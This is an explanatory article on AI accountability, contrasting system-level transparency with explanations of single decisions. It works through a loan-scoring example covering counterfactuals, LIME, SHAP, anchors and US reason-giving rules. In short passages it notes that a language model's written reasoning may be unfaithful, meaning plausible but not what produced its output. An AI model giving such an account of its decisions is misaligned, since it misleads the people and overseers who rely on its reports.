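# System-Level Transparency and Decision-Level Explanation in AI Accountability

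## System information, decision explanations and what accountability requires

System-level transparency and decision-level explanation are two kinds of information that organisations provide, voluntarily or because the law requires it, to make AI systems answerable. System-level transparency is information about an AI system as a whole, including its purpose, underlying data, test results, known limits and incidents. Decision-level explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output or decision, usually given to the person affected or the person relying on the system. Both have advocates among lawyers, computer scientists and political theorists, who disagree over what each is for and whether the two together are enough.

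Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, a credit-scoring system rates her a poor risk, and the bank turns her down. The bank could tell her several things about the system, starting with the fact that software scored her. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* points out that loan applicants may not know whether a person, a hand-written rule or a machine-learned model made the decision. The bank could also name the provider, the firm that built the system. (The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions.) It could tell her what the score is meant to predict, what sorts of data go into it, how many sound borrowers it wrongly rejects and whether that number is worse for some groups, how often loan officers overrule it, and what complaints it has drawn. She could learn all of this without having applied.

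The bank could explain her own case by telling her the score she received and showing her the records it used. It could give her a feature attribution, which is a set of numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ to change the decision ("with £3,000 less debt you would have got the loan"). *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give refused applicants a statement of reasons. An explanation in any of these forms may be unfaithful, meaning that it sounds plausible but does not correctly describe what produced the output. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes on the way to its answer, may be unfaithful in the same way.

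### Four distinctions

Debates about these two kinds of information tend to conflate several questions: whether the information concerns the system or one decision, when it arrives, who may see it, and whether it describes a decision or justifies it.

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, separated the first two of these questions in the course of a legal argument about the European Union's data protection law. In their scheme an explanation can concern system functionality, meaning the general logic, significance and expected consequences of a system, or it can concern a specific decision, meaning the reasons and individual circumstances behind one outcome. It can also come before the decision or after it. They illustrate the scheme with credit scoring:

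| | System functionality | Specific decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Types of data considered, categories in the decision tree, purpose of the score, its likely effect on credit terms such as the interest rate | Normally impossible, because there is no decision yet |
| After the decision | The same information | The applicant's score, the data about her that the system considered, the weight each item carried |

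If the model is simple and the lender has disclosed it in full, however, an applicant can in principle work out the reasons for her decision in advance. Suppose the lender publishes this rule: two points for each year in your current job, minus three for each missed payment, and a loan for anyone with at least five points. An applicant with four years in her job and one missed payment has 8 − 3 = 5 points and knows that she will get the loan. With a second missed payment she would have 2 points, and would know before applying that the lender will refuse her and why. The published rule therefore explains every decision made under it. Applicants could not work out their decisions this way from a deep neural network, because its output can depend on thousands of features and millions of weights, as *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) describes.

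*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a local explanation, which covers one algorithmic decision, from a global explanation, which covers how the whole algorithm works. A global explanation provides only part of system-level transparency because it is limited to the algorithm. For the credit model, it might show that debt relative to income weighs most heavily across all applicants, but it would not show why the bank bought the system, whether loan officers ever depart from the score, or what has happened to rejected applicants.

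Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, treat automated decision-making as a process that starts when someone commissions a system, continues through model design, the choice of training data, testing and individual decisions, and ends with the effects of those decisions and any later investigation. The model is one component of this process. They argue that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or in mistaken assumptions about its use, and that members of the public care more about purposes and outcomes than about how machine learning works. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) lists some of the facts that tend to stay obscure, none of which could be recovered from the model's code: the public purpose behind an algorithm, the contract terms on who owns and can access the data, and the plans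 for validating the system and following up on it.

"Global explanation" can mean a description of a model in one document and most of what system-level transparency covers in another. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Commission's expert group on AI counts organisational processes, design choices and the rationale for deployment as matters for explanation.

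Who can see information is a separate question from whether it describes a system or a single decision. Public disclosure is system-level information that anyone can read, but much system-level information never becomes public. Source code and training data may go to a court or to accident investigators. Beaudouin and colleagues think their release is warranted in those settings, and expect source code to add little in others. Explanations of individual decisions can also stay confidential. A bank could show a regulator ten thousand of them that the public never sees. A person may also be unable to get system-level information that bears directly on her. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected intellectual property.

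The last distinction is between causal explanation and justification. An explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification also gives reasons why the decision was right or just. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) makes this distinction for legal reason-giving, and the experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed made a similar one between descriptive and normative explainability. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk gives the example of a child protection algorithm that rates a child as high-risk because of the parent's postcode or shopping habits. Knowing this tells the parent what caused the rating but gives them no reason to think it was appropriate.

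Justification can also have different targets. Pamuk names five: the outcome in an individual case, the decision rule, the choice of what the system should optimise, how well its makers trained it to do so, and its effects across society. In a system-level justification, those responsible for a system publicly defend its goals, trade-offs and effects on different groups. In the loan applicant's case, the bank would argue publicly that its way of balancing bad debts against wrongly rejected borrowers is fair. That argument might include an accuracy figure, but a bank can publish accuracy figures without making the argument.

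### Sources of opacity

System information and decision explanations are both meant to remedy opacity, which has several causes. In a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, Jenna Burrell identified three: deliberate secrecy, usually to protect commercial interests; a lack of technical skill among the people examining the system; and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and human reasoning, which prevents even skilled readers from understanding complex models. Cobbe and colleagues extend these causes from models to whole decision processes.

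Disclosure, whether to everyone or to a regulator bound by confidentiality, is the obvious answer to secrecy. A decision-level explanation can partly overcome secrecy, because a provider can state a counterfactual without revealing the model, but the rest stays hidden. More disclosure may not help a reader without technical skill. Beaudouin and colleagues observe that transparency can simply mean making information available as it stands. Someone then has to turn it into a form that the reader can follow, whether it is source code or a table of feature attributions.

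Complexity is harder to overcome than secrecy, because even full access to a large neural network does not show an engineer why it refused a particular applicant. The usual remedies are to use explanation software, which approximates the model, or to choose a simpler model from the start. But people can often find out what a system does without knowing how it works. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, without seeing its source code. They compared its risk scores with what defendants later did and reported bias against black defendants, which the company disputed. Information about results can thus be gathered even when a system is secret and complex, though it does not explain why any one defendant received a particular score.

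Cobbe and colleagues add a cause of opacity that neither publication nor explanation can fix. In what they call unwitting opacity, the people who design and run a system do not think to record what they did. If the bank kept no note of why it chose its cut-off score, it has no record of the reason to disclose. Cobbe and colleagues also warn of too much information, citing work by Stohl and others on how an organisation can deliberately or carelessly bury relevant facts under irrelevant ones.

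### Accountability as a relationship

Much of the writing on AI borrows its definition of accountability from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which appeared in 2007 and dealt with the institutions of the European Union. In his narrow sense, accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and defend its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. (Bovens's own wording is slightly looser on the last point: the actor "may face consequences", whoever imposes them.)

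The actor in the loan case is the bank, and perhaps the provider too, but not the software. Busuioc insists that responsibility lies with the people and organisations that build, buy and use a system. The forum is a particular person or body, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist, and the actor must have some obligation to it. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit (a structured examination of a system by someone other than the team that built it). But an actor free to give any account it pleases falls outside the definition.

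The actor then explains what it did, what resulted, what procedures it followed and, especially after a failure, why. This account includes both kinds of information. Error rates and test results describe the bank's conduct across all its applicants, and the explanation of one refusal describes its conduct in a single case. Neither is complete if it covers only the software. A feature attribution for a credit score, for example, does not show what the loan officer did with the score. Busuioc observes that algorithms in the public sector mostly inform human decisions, so a forum has to examine both how the system reached its output and what the official did with it.

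The next stage is questioning, in which the forum must be able to challenge both the adequacy of the information and the legitimacy of the conduct. Good disclosure helps the forum ask sharper questions, but publishing a document does not oblige anyone to answer them. Similarly, an applicant who receives a letter of reasons from a bank can pursue the matter with the bank only if someone there has to answer the applicant's next letter.

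The forum then passes judgement, which requires a standard as well as facts. For example, the system might wrongly reject 8 per cent of sound borrowers in one group and 14 per cent in another. These rates are facts about the system, but whether the gap is tolerable depends on law, policy or professional norms, and further measurement of the model will not settle it.

Finally, the actor may face consequences, such as a fine, an order to pay damages, a veto on its decision, or bad publicity. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, whether or not they follow, separates being held to account from a non-committal provision of information. The forum itself need not impose them. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still expose mismanagement and leave a parliament to act. The information a bank publishes can help such a body use its powers, but cannot give it powers it lacks.

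Bovens calls open government and freedom of information important prerequisites for accountability, but denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by a specific forum. By this definition, decision-level explanation doesn't amount to accountability either, though it is at least addressed to someone in particular.

Accounts differ on whether that addressee counts as a forum. Binns (2017) argues in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that accountable decision-makers owe their decision subjects a justification for the system's outputs. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) goes further and holds that being harmed through blameworthy action almost always makes someone a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead adds the public as a third party beside the actor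 and the forum, with courts often arbitrating between them. On a strict reading of Bovens, the refused applicant is a forum only if she can question the bank and the bank may face consequences as a result. Many applicants cannot question the bank or impose consequences on their own, and depend on a regulator or a court to do so.

### Trust and the four uses

Trust and accountability are different aims, although policy documents often name them together. *Transparency and Accountability* describes trust as a user's belief that the system has their interest in mind, and their acceptance of the risk that it will make mistakes. Trust saves the user from checking every output, but it is dangerous when the system is not trustworthy. A trustworthy system is reliable and competent for the task in question, whether or not anyone trusts it. Warranted trust increases or decreases with the system's trustworthiness.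 The Commission's expert group uses "trustworthy" more broadly, for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust.

A bank that publishes a polished report on a poor credit model may gain trust without becoming more trustworthy. Pamuk makes a related objection to trust-based arguments for transparency: even if openness makes citizens more trusting (which the philosopher Onora O'Neill has questioned), their trust may not be well placed when they cannot evaluate what they read.

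Information about an AI system is therefore useful or useless for some purpose and to somebody. Four purposes matter most here:

- Placing trust. People who rely on a system, such as loan officers and doctors, want to know when to follow it and when to check it, and the wider public wants to know whether to accept its use at all.
- Changing or overturning a decision. This is the concern of the person affected, and it divides into recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances so that a later decision is favourable, and contestation, which means challenging the decision as wrong. An applicant who pays off a debt and reapplies is seeking recourse. One who shows that the debt was never hers is contesting.
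- Assessing a system against the law. Regulators and auditors need to establish whether it is lawful and safe across all the cases it handles.
- Finding faults. Developers want to know what went wrong inside the system and how to repair it.

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) defines a system as transparent to a role when it can in principle provide the information that the role needs. People in different roles can need different information about the same event. Beaudouin and colleagues imagine a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. Engineers investigating the failure afterwards need a detailed record of the car's decision-making, which would be useless to the driver at the wheel.

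People facing a single decision sometimes want information about the system rather than an explanation of that decision. *Transparency and Accountability* describes a study in which researchers asked radiologists what they would need to know to trust an automated cancer prognosis system. Many of the radiologists' questions concerned the system as a whole: how it compared with human experts, what was difficult for it, how varied its training data were, and whether its judgments leaned a certain way compared with those of their colleagues.

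## The kinds of explanation given for a single decision

A lender can explain a refusal with a counterfactual or with feature attributions. It can also list its main reasons, give a rule that covers the case, point to similar past applicants, or show the applicant the scoring rule. If a language model made the decision, the lender can provide the model's written reasoning. These explanations answer different questions, and an invented example makes the differences easy to check.

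A bank scores its applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 2.6:

score = 0.4 × income (in $10,000s) + 0.3 × account balance (in $1,000s) − 0.5 × missed payments

The applicant earns $45,000, has $3,000 in her account and has missed two payments. She scores 1.8 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 1.7, and the bank refuses her.

### The rule itself

With a model this small, the bank can show her the formula, and she can see that she fell 0.9 short and test any change she likes. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call a simple model its own best explanation because it represents itself perfectly and people can understand it. The formula doesn't show why the bank lets one missed payment cancel out $12,500 of income, which is a matter of justification.

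Many real scorecards have a similar structure. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the conventional kind. The lender divides each characteristic into bands and gives each band a value based on how common it is among borrowers who defaulted relative to those who did not. The lender then multiplies the values by fitted coefficients and adds up the points. Every applicant in a band gets the same value, so using 85 per cent of available credit counts the same whether the applicant has a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent arrears.

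In gradient-boosted trees, which add the outputs of many small decision trees, the effect of heavy borrowing can depend on the rest of the record. But nobody can read several hundred trees as a single rule. Some critics conclude that lenders should use simple models instead. Most other kinds of explanation are designed to work without a readable rule.

### Principal reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator of consumer finance, sets out in its *Comment for 1002.9* what a lender's statement of reasons must contain under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. It does not have to give any particular number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also does not have to explain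 how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough.

The applicant in the example might therefore receive a letter listing her account balance, her missed payments and her income. She would learn which factors hurt her application, but not how much each one mattered or how far she was from approval.

Lenders' use of unusual data in credit scoring raised the question of how specific their reasons must be. In a circular on AI and complex credit models, the CFPB (2024) considered an algorithm that rejects an applicant because of her profession. A lender that gave the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if it believed that profession mattered only as a sign of future earnings. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws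 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025). It also withdrew an earlier circular, under which a complex algorithm did not excuse a lender from giving reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page dates that withdrawal to 12 May 2025. The requirement that reasons be accurate does not depend on either circular, since it is part of the commentary on Regulation B.

### Counterfactuals

The bank could give the applicant a counterfactual by writing that it refused her with a balance of $3,000 but would have approved her with $6,000. The higher balance would contribute 1.8 instead of 0.9, raising her score to exactly 2.6. She would also have been approved with an income of $67,500, with no missed payments (a score of 2.7), or with a combination of changes, such as one fewer missed payment and $10,000 more income.

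*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Software can find a counterfactual by running the model on altered versions of an application and searching for the one closest to the original that the model approves. The applicant learns how the decision depended on facts about her.

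"Nearest" requires a measure of distance. In dollars, $3,000 more in the account is a much smaller change than $22,500 more in income. But suppose the software divides each change by the usual spread among applicants, say $2,000 for balances and $20,000 for incomes. The balance then has to change by 1.5 times its usual spread and the income by only 1.125 times, so the software reports the income, which she will probably find harder to change. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open. They suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one, and that the choice should take account of what a person can change.

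They say counterfactuals can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. The example is most useful for the third purpose, because it gives the applicant a savings target. It is less useful for contesting the refusal. If the two missed payments belong to somebody else, the counterfactual about missed payments shows that correcting the record would get her the loan, but it would not alert her to the mistake. She may also assume that saving more than the target can only help, or that the target will still hold when she is two years older. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that both assumptions can be wrong when the model is complex.

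### Feature attributions

LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods of feature attribution, arrive at their numbers differently.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The software generates many altered versions of the case and runs the model on each. It gives the versions weights that shrink with their distance from the original, then fits a simple linear model to the weighted results. This linear model is a local surrogate: it stands in for the real model near that one applicant, and its coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

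L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the real model, πₓ is the weighting by closeness to the case x, L is the weighted squared error of g as an imitation of f, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features.

If the software applied this method to the bank's score in its original units, the surrogate would have coefficients of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5, because the score is already linear. Suppose the bank adds a rule that deducts a further 0.6 from anyone who has both a balance under $4,000 and at least two missed payments, so that the applicant now scores 1.1. A surrogate built only from cases with balances under $4,000 would still have a coefficient of 0.3 for the balance. One built from a wider neighbourhood would have a larger coefficient, because some of the altered cases would have balances high enough to avoid the deduction. Whoever sets the width of the neighbourhood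 therefore affects the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, though the software can estimate how well the surrogate fits and report this to the user.

LIME's coefficients are slopes, which show how the score would move if a feature moved. SHAP instead accounts for a gap between this applicant's score and a baseline, such as the average score of all applicants. It uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. The calculation starts at the baseline, with none of the applicant's features known, and then reveals them one at a time, recording how much the expected score changes at each step. Because the change can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

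φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The value v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set containing one other feature, and 1/3 when S contains both other features.

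For a linear score the order makes no difference. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are independent of one another, each attribution is just the feature's weight times the distance between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant earns $55,000, has $5,000 in the account and has missed one payment, for a score of 3.2. The refused applicant's attributions are then:

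- income: 0.4 × (4.5 − 5.5) = −0.4
- balance: 0.3 × (3 − 5) = −0.6
- missed payments: −0.5 × (2 − 1) = −0.5

They add up to −1.5, which is the gap between her 1.7 and the average of 3.2.

Restoring the extra deduction changes two of the attributions when she is again compared with one average applicant. If the calculation reveals her missed payments before her balance, the balance triggers the deduction, and the calculation attributes the full 0.6 to it. In the opposite order, it attributes the 0.6 to missed payments. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each receives half the deduction, and the attributions become −0.9 for balance and −0.8 for missed payments. Income stays at −0.4. The total is −2.1, the gap between 1.1 and 3.2.

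Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up feature contributions, only this division meets three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output; a missing feature must receive zero; and if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. The proof establishes how to divide the gap once v is fixed, but people still have to choose v by deciding what it means not to know a feature. Lundberg and Lee define v by averaging over the values that would be likely given the known features. Software often simplifies this by filling in the unknown features with values from other applicants, as though the features were independent. It also has to approximate the sum, because the number of subsets grows from eight with three features to more than a billion with thirty.

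An attribution measures how much a feature contributed to the model's score, which may differ from how much information the feature adds about the borrower's risk. Sudjianto and Burakov make this point about late payments, recent credit inquiries and heavy card use, which can all be signs of the same financial stress. Once a lender knows the first two, card use may add little information about default, even if it accounts for a large share of the score. They propose measuring that information separately, by comparing the odds of default with and without the feature, given everything else on file. The result doesn't depend on the weight the bank's model gives the feature. Suppose people who match the rest of an applicant's record default 10 per cent of the time, and those who also match her card use default 20 per cent of the time. Her card use then multiplies the odds of default by 2.25,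 from 0.10/0.90 to 0.20/0.80.

### The comparison group

The main reason for the refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Compared with the average applicant, it is the account balance, at −0.6. Compared with the average approved applicant, who might earn $65,000, have $6,000 in the account and have no missed payments, it is the missed payments. The table also includes a comparison with applicants who only just passed, using assumed averages of $50,000 in income, $2,000 in the account and no missed payments.

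| Comparison group | Group's score | Income | Balance | Missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | Balance |
| All approved applicants | 4.4 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.0 | Missed payments |
| Applicants who only just passed | 2.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −1.0 | Missed payments |

Every row uses the same applicant and formula, and every figure is correct. Her balance even counts in her favour when she is compared with the applicants who only just passed.

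This affects lenders' letters because the CFPB commentary accepts more than one method of choosing the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. For a linear score, these are the calculations in the last and first rows, respectively. Two banks using the same formula on the same applicant could therefore both follow an accepted method, yet one could list the balance first in its letter and the other could leave it out. With only three factors, the applicant might guess the rest, but she would have little chance if the scorecard had thirty factors and the letter gave four reasons.

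The effect also appears with more realistic models. In a simulation modelled on credit bureau data, Sudjianto and Burakov examined an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of her revolving credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to her shortfall. They then compared her with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were closer to hers. These applicants used 27 per cent of their revolving credit on average, and her credit use now contributed most. *Do not explain without context* (2021) reports that the explanation for one credit applicant similarly depended on whether the comparison was with all applicants, people who had repaid or people who had defaulted. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018), changing the reference point could alter an explanation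 as much as changing the applicant's profile did. The attributions varied less when the researchers restricted the reference points to the ten closest candidates on the boundary between approval and refusal.

SHAP values can differ between comparison groups without any error in the arithmetic, because SHAP estimates contributions relative to a background dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing this dataset changes the distribution the method approximates. Comparing the rejected applicant with all applicants shows why she scored below the typical one, while comparing her with those who only just passed shows what separates her from people who got the loan. The second comparison is probably closer to what she wants to know, but she has to know which group the bank used. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) treats access to the background distribution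 as necessary for interpreting the numbers usefully.

### Sufficient rules and similar cases

An attribution does not show which other cases it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, illustrate the problem with a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. LIME correctly shows that "not" pushes the phrase "not bad" towards positive, but a reader might wrongly expect the word to do the same in "not good". They propose instead explaining the output with an if-then rule, called an anchor. When the rule's conditions hold, changing the other features almost never changes the model's output.

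The search for an anchor begins with an empty rule. The software tries adding conditions that are true of the case and generates altered cases that satisfy each candidate rule. It then measures each rule's precision, the proportion of altered cases for which the model gives the same output as it gave for the original. It keeps the most precise candidate and adds conditions until the rule's precision very probably exceeds a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95 per cent. If several rules pass, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, which is the one that applies to the most cases.

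For the refused applicant, one candidate rule is "balance of $3,000 or less and at least two missed payments". Anyone who fits this description must earn at least $67,500 to reach 2.6. If fewer than one in twenty of the generated cases earn that much, the rule passes. She would learn from it that a change in her income alone is unlikely to help, although the counterfactual has already shown that a large enough rise would.

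Precision here measures agreement with the model, not with the facts. A rule could predict the bank's refusals perfectly even if most of the people it covered would have repaid. Such a rule can still expose a problem with the system. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to predict whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and one of its anchors included being male and being black. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

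Similar past cases are a more familiar kind of explanation. The bank's software finds the earlier applicants most similar to the current one and shows her what the bank decided for them. It might find a man with an income of $46,000, savings of $2,500 and two missed payments, whom the bank refused, and a woman with an income of $50,000, savings of $3,500 and no missed payments, whom it approved. The comparison suggests that the missed payments mattered, though the two people also differ in income and savings. As with counterfactuals, someone has to decide what makes two applicants similar. The bank's formula also didn't use either case to calculate her score, so the cases illustrate its behaviour without describing how it reached the score. They would be a more direct explanation if the system made decisions by looking up the most similar past cases.

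Past cases could in principle also show whether the bank's predictions tend to be right. However, as Sudjianto and Burakov observe, a lender usually sees repayment only on the loans it made. The bank can show the applicant that it refused ten people like her, but not whether they would have repaid.

### A language model's written reasoning

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole application. The model might write that the applicant has adequate income and some savings, but that two missed payments suggest trouble managing debt, and then recommend refusal. It generates this text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the application and the text so far, so reasoning written before the recommendation can influence it. If a loan officer asks for reasons afterwards, the model generates a new text, which cannot have influenced the earlier recommendation.

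Written reasoning can cover things that have no column in a scorecard, such as a letter explaining why payments were late. It also reads like the reasons a person would give, and the applicant can dispute it line by line. But it contains no weights unless the text includes some, and even then nothing guarantees that those weights determined the result. To check, a bank could delete the missed payments from the file and run the model again. If the model still recommended refusal, the missed payments were not decisive, even if the text suggested they were. Researchers have developed more careful versions of this test to measure how faithful such reasoning is.

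### Decisions by agents

All of these methods assume there is one output to explain. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and uses other software, so there may be no single obvious output to explain. A lending agent, for example, could collect bank statements, decide which accounts to count, order a credit report, run the scoring formula, email the applicant about a missing document and close the file when she doesn't reply.

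Suppose the agent overlooks a savings account containing $4,000. It enters a balance of $3,000, the formula returns 1.7, and the bank sends a refusal that cites her low balance. Every explanation of that score would be accurate, but including the savings account would raise her balance to $7,000 and her score to 2.9. The outcome therefore depended on the agent's choice of accounts, which came several steps before anything that looked like a lending decision.

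Counting each of the agent's hundreds of small actions as a decision would make its choice of accounts hard to find, and counting only the final refusal would leave that choice out. A workable test is whether the agent had another option at that step that would have changed the outcome for the person affected. The choice of accounts passes this test, but the wording of the email probably doesn't. A failure to act can also pass, such as when an agent never forwards an application to the person who could have approved it.

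Regulation B already applies a similar idea to decisions made in stages. According to the CFPB commentary, a lender that uses both a credit score and a human assessment must give reasons from the stage the applicant failed, or from both if the score fell in a grey area and an officer then refused the application. A lender that had enough information to decide can't give "incomplete application" as its reason. These rules work because there are few stages and the lender knows which one the applicant failed. When a lender uses an agent, it needs a record of the agent's steps, including what the agent looked at and what alternatives it had.

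Counterfactuals become harder to calculate too. If the applicant's balance had been different, the agent might have ordered different reports or asked other questions, so the bank would have to rerun the whole process instead of just recalculating the final score. Agents built on language models may also act differently on identical inputs. The bank might then be able to tell her only that the agent approved the loan in eight out of ten reruns with $6,000 in the account.

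### Matching explanations to questions

The table assesses each kind of explanation against four questions. The entries under "Was it right?" are cautious, partly because Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors, even combined with sound human intuitions, can show at most that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, not that it erred in hers. The entries under "Is the system sound?" concern a single explanation. Several explanations together can reveal more about the system, and Ribeiro and colleagues designed a companion to LIME that selects a representative set of explained predictions for people judging a whole model.

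| Kind of explanation | Why? | What can I change? | Was it right? | Is the system sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons | Names the main factors, without amounts | Suggests where to look, but sets no target | Helps if a listed factor rests on a wrong record | No |
| Counterfactual | Partly: shows changes that would have reversed the decision | Yes, with amounts | Shows whether a disputed fact would matter, not whether it is wrong | No |
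| Feature attribution | Yes, relative to a baseline (SHAP) or as local slopes (LIME) | Indirectly: gives no target | May draw attention to a suspicious factor | Rarely, from one case |
| Sufficient rule | Yes: gives conditions that nearly settle the output | Shows which changes are unlikely to help | No: its precision measures agreement with the model | Sometimes, if the rule contains an improper condition |
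| Similar past cases | Only by analogy | Suggests changes, if some of the cases were approvals | May reveal inconsistent treatment | Little, especially where outcomes after refusal are unknown |
| Readable rule | Yes, in full | Yes, by calculation | Shows whether the bank followed its rule, not whether she would have repaid | Partly: shows the logic but not the error rates |
| Written reasoning | Only if it is faithful | Perhaps, but any target needs testing | Gives her statements to check and dispute | No |

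## The case for publishing information about AI systems

An explanation of one refusal rarely shows how a lender's system treats people in general. Suppose a bank refuses 20 per cent of applicants in one district and 35 per cent of applicants with similar finances in another. Every refused applicant could receive a letter that accurately explains her refusal by her own balance or missed payments, and still not learn about the gap. Anyone who could see both refusal rates would notice it. Supporters of public disclosure argue that outsiders need figures like these because they cannot work them out from single cases.

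The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) make a similar case for incident reporting, which they describe as a way to monitor the effects of AI after its release. A user who sees a system fail once cannot tell whether it was a fluke, but fifty reports of the same failure suggest a fault in the system.

The legislature also expected transparency to help competition. Buyers can compare providers only if they report the same things in the same way. A hospital learns little, for example, if one supplier gives error rates by age group and another gives a single accuracy figure. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, therefore want AI companies to report on standard topics in standard formats, as companies do in financial reporting.

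Publication may also make companies more careful about what they claim, because rivals, researchers and former employees can all check what they publish. A salesperson who assures one customer that a model is safe, by contrast, takes little risk. Outsiders can also hold companies to public promises. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that British lawmakers questioned Google's delay in releasing documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model because the company had publicly committed to releasing it.

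The last argument for publication is that it helps people who do not know that a system judged them. A job applicant may never learn that software ranked her four-hundredth, so she cannot ask for an explanation. If the employer must publicly disclose that it uses such software, a union or a journalist can investigate on her behalf. A notice sent with every decision would reach some of these people, but not someone who never applied because an advertising system did not show her the job.

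### What organisations publish

Two proposals from the late 2010s shaped most current documentation. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document describing its purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a similar document for trained models, which states a model's intended uses and reports its performance separately for different groups of people.

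The leading AI companies now release system cards with their main models. These can run to more than a hundred pages and mostly report tests of what the model can do, how people could misuse it and how well the safeguards work. Even a long card can omit basic information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 developers of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Six, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Coverage can also shrink from one model to the next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how the company detected misuse and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user, but the card for its later model o3 included much less about enforcement.

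Governments publish registers of the algorithms their agencies use. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies record what a tool does, why they use it, what data it needs and how staff oversee it. The Netherlands has a national Algorithm Register, where ministries, municipalities and other agencies describe their algorithms. Deployers write the entries, so the entries can include facts that a provider's model card cannot. For instance, the maker of a fraud-scoring model may not know whether a benefits office responds to a high score by stopping payments or by sending a caseworker to investigate.

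Safety frameworks set out how a company will test its models for severe dangers and what results would lead it to add protections or withhold a model. Incident and misuse reports cover what happened after release. Allison-Hope and Wallace cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse it had disrupted, including a domestic surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents to track how well 13 providers publish such information.

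### Duties in law

Developers began publishing system cards and safety frameworks voluntarily. Three American states have since made them compulsory for developers of the largest models, while the European Union and Australia have adopted different kinds of disclosure rules. The table shows the rules as of 5 December 2026.

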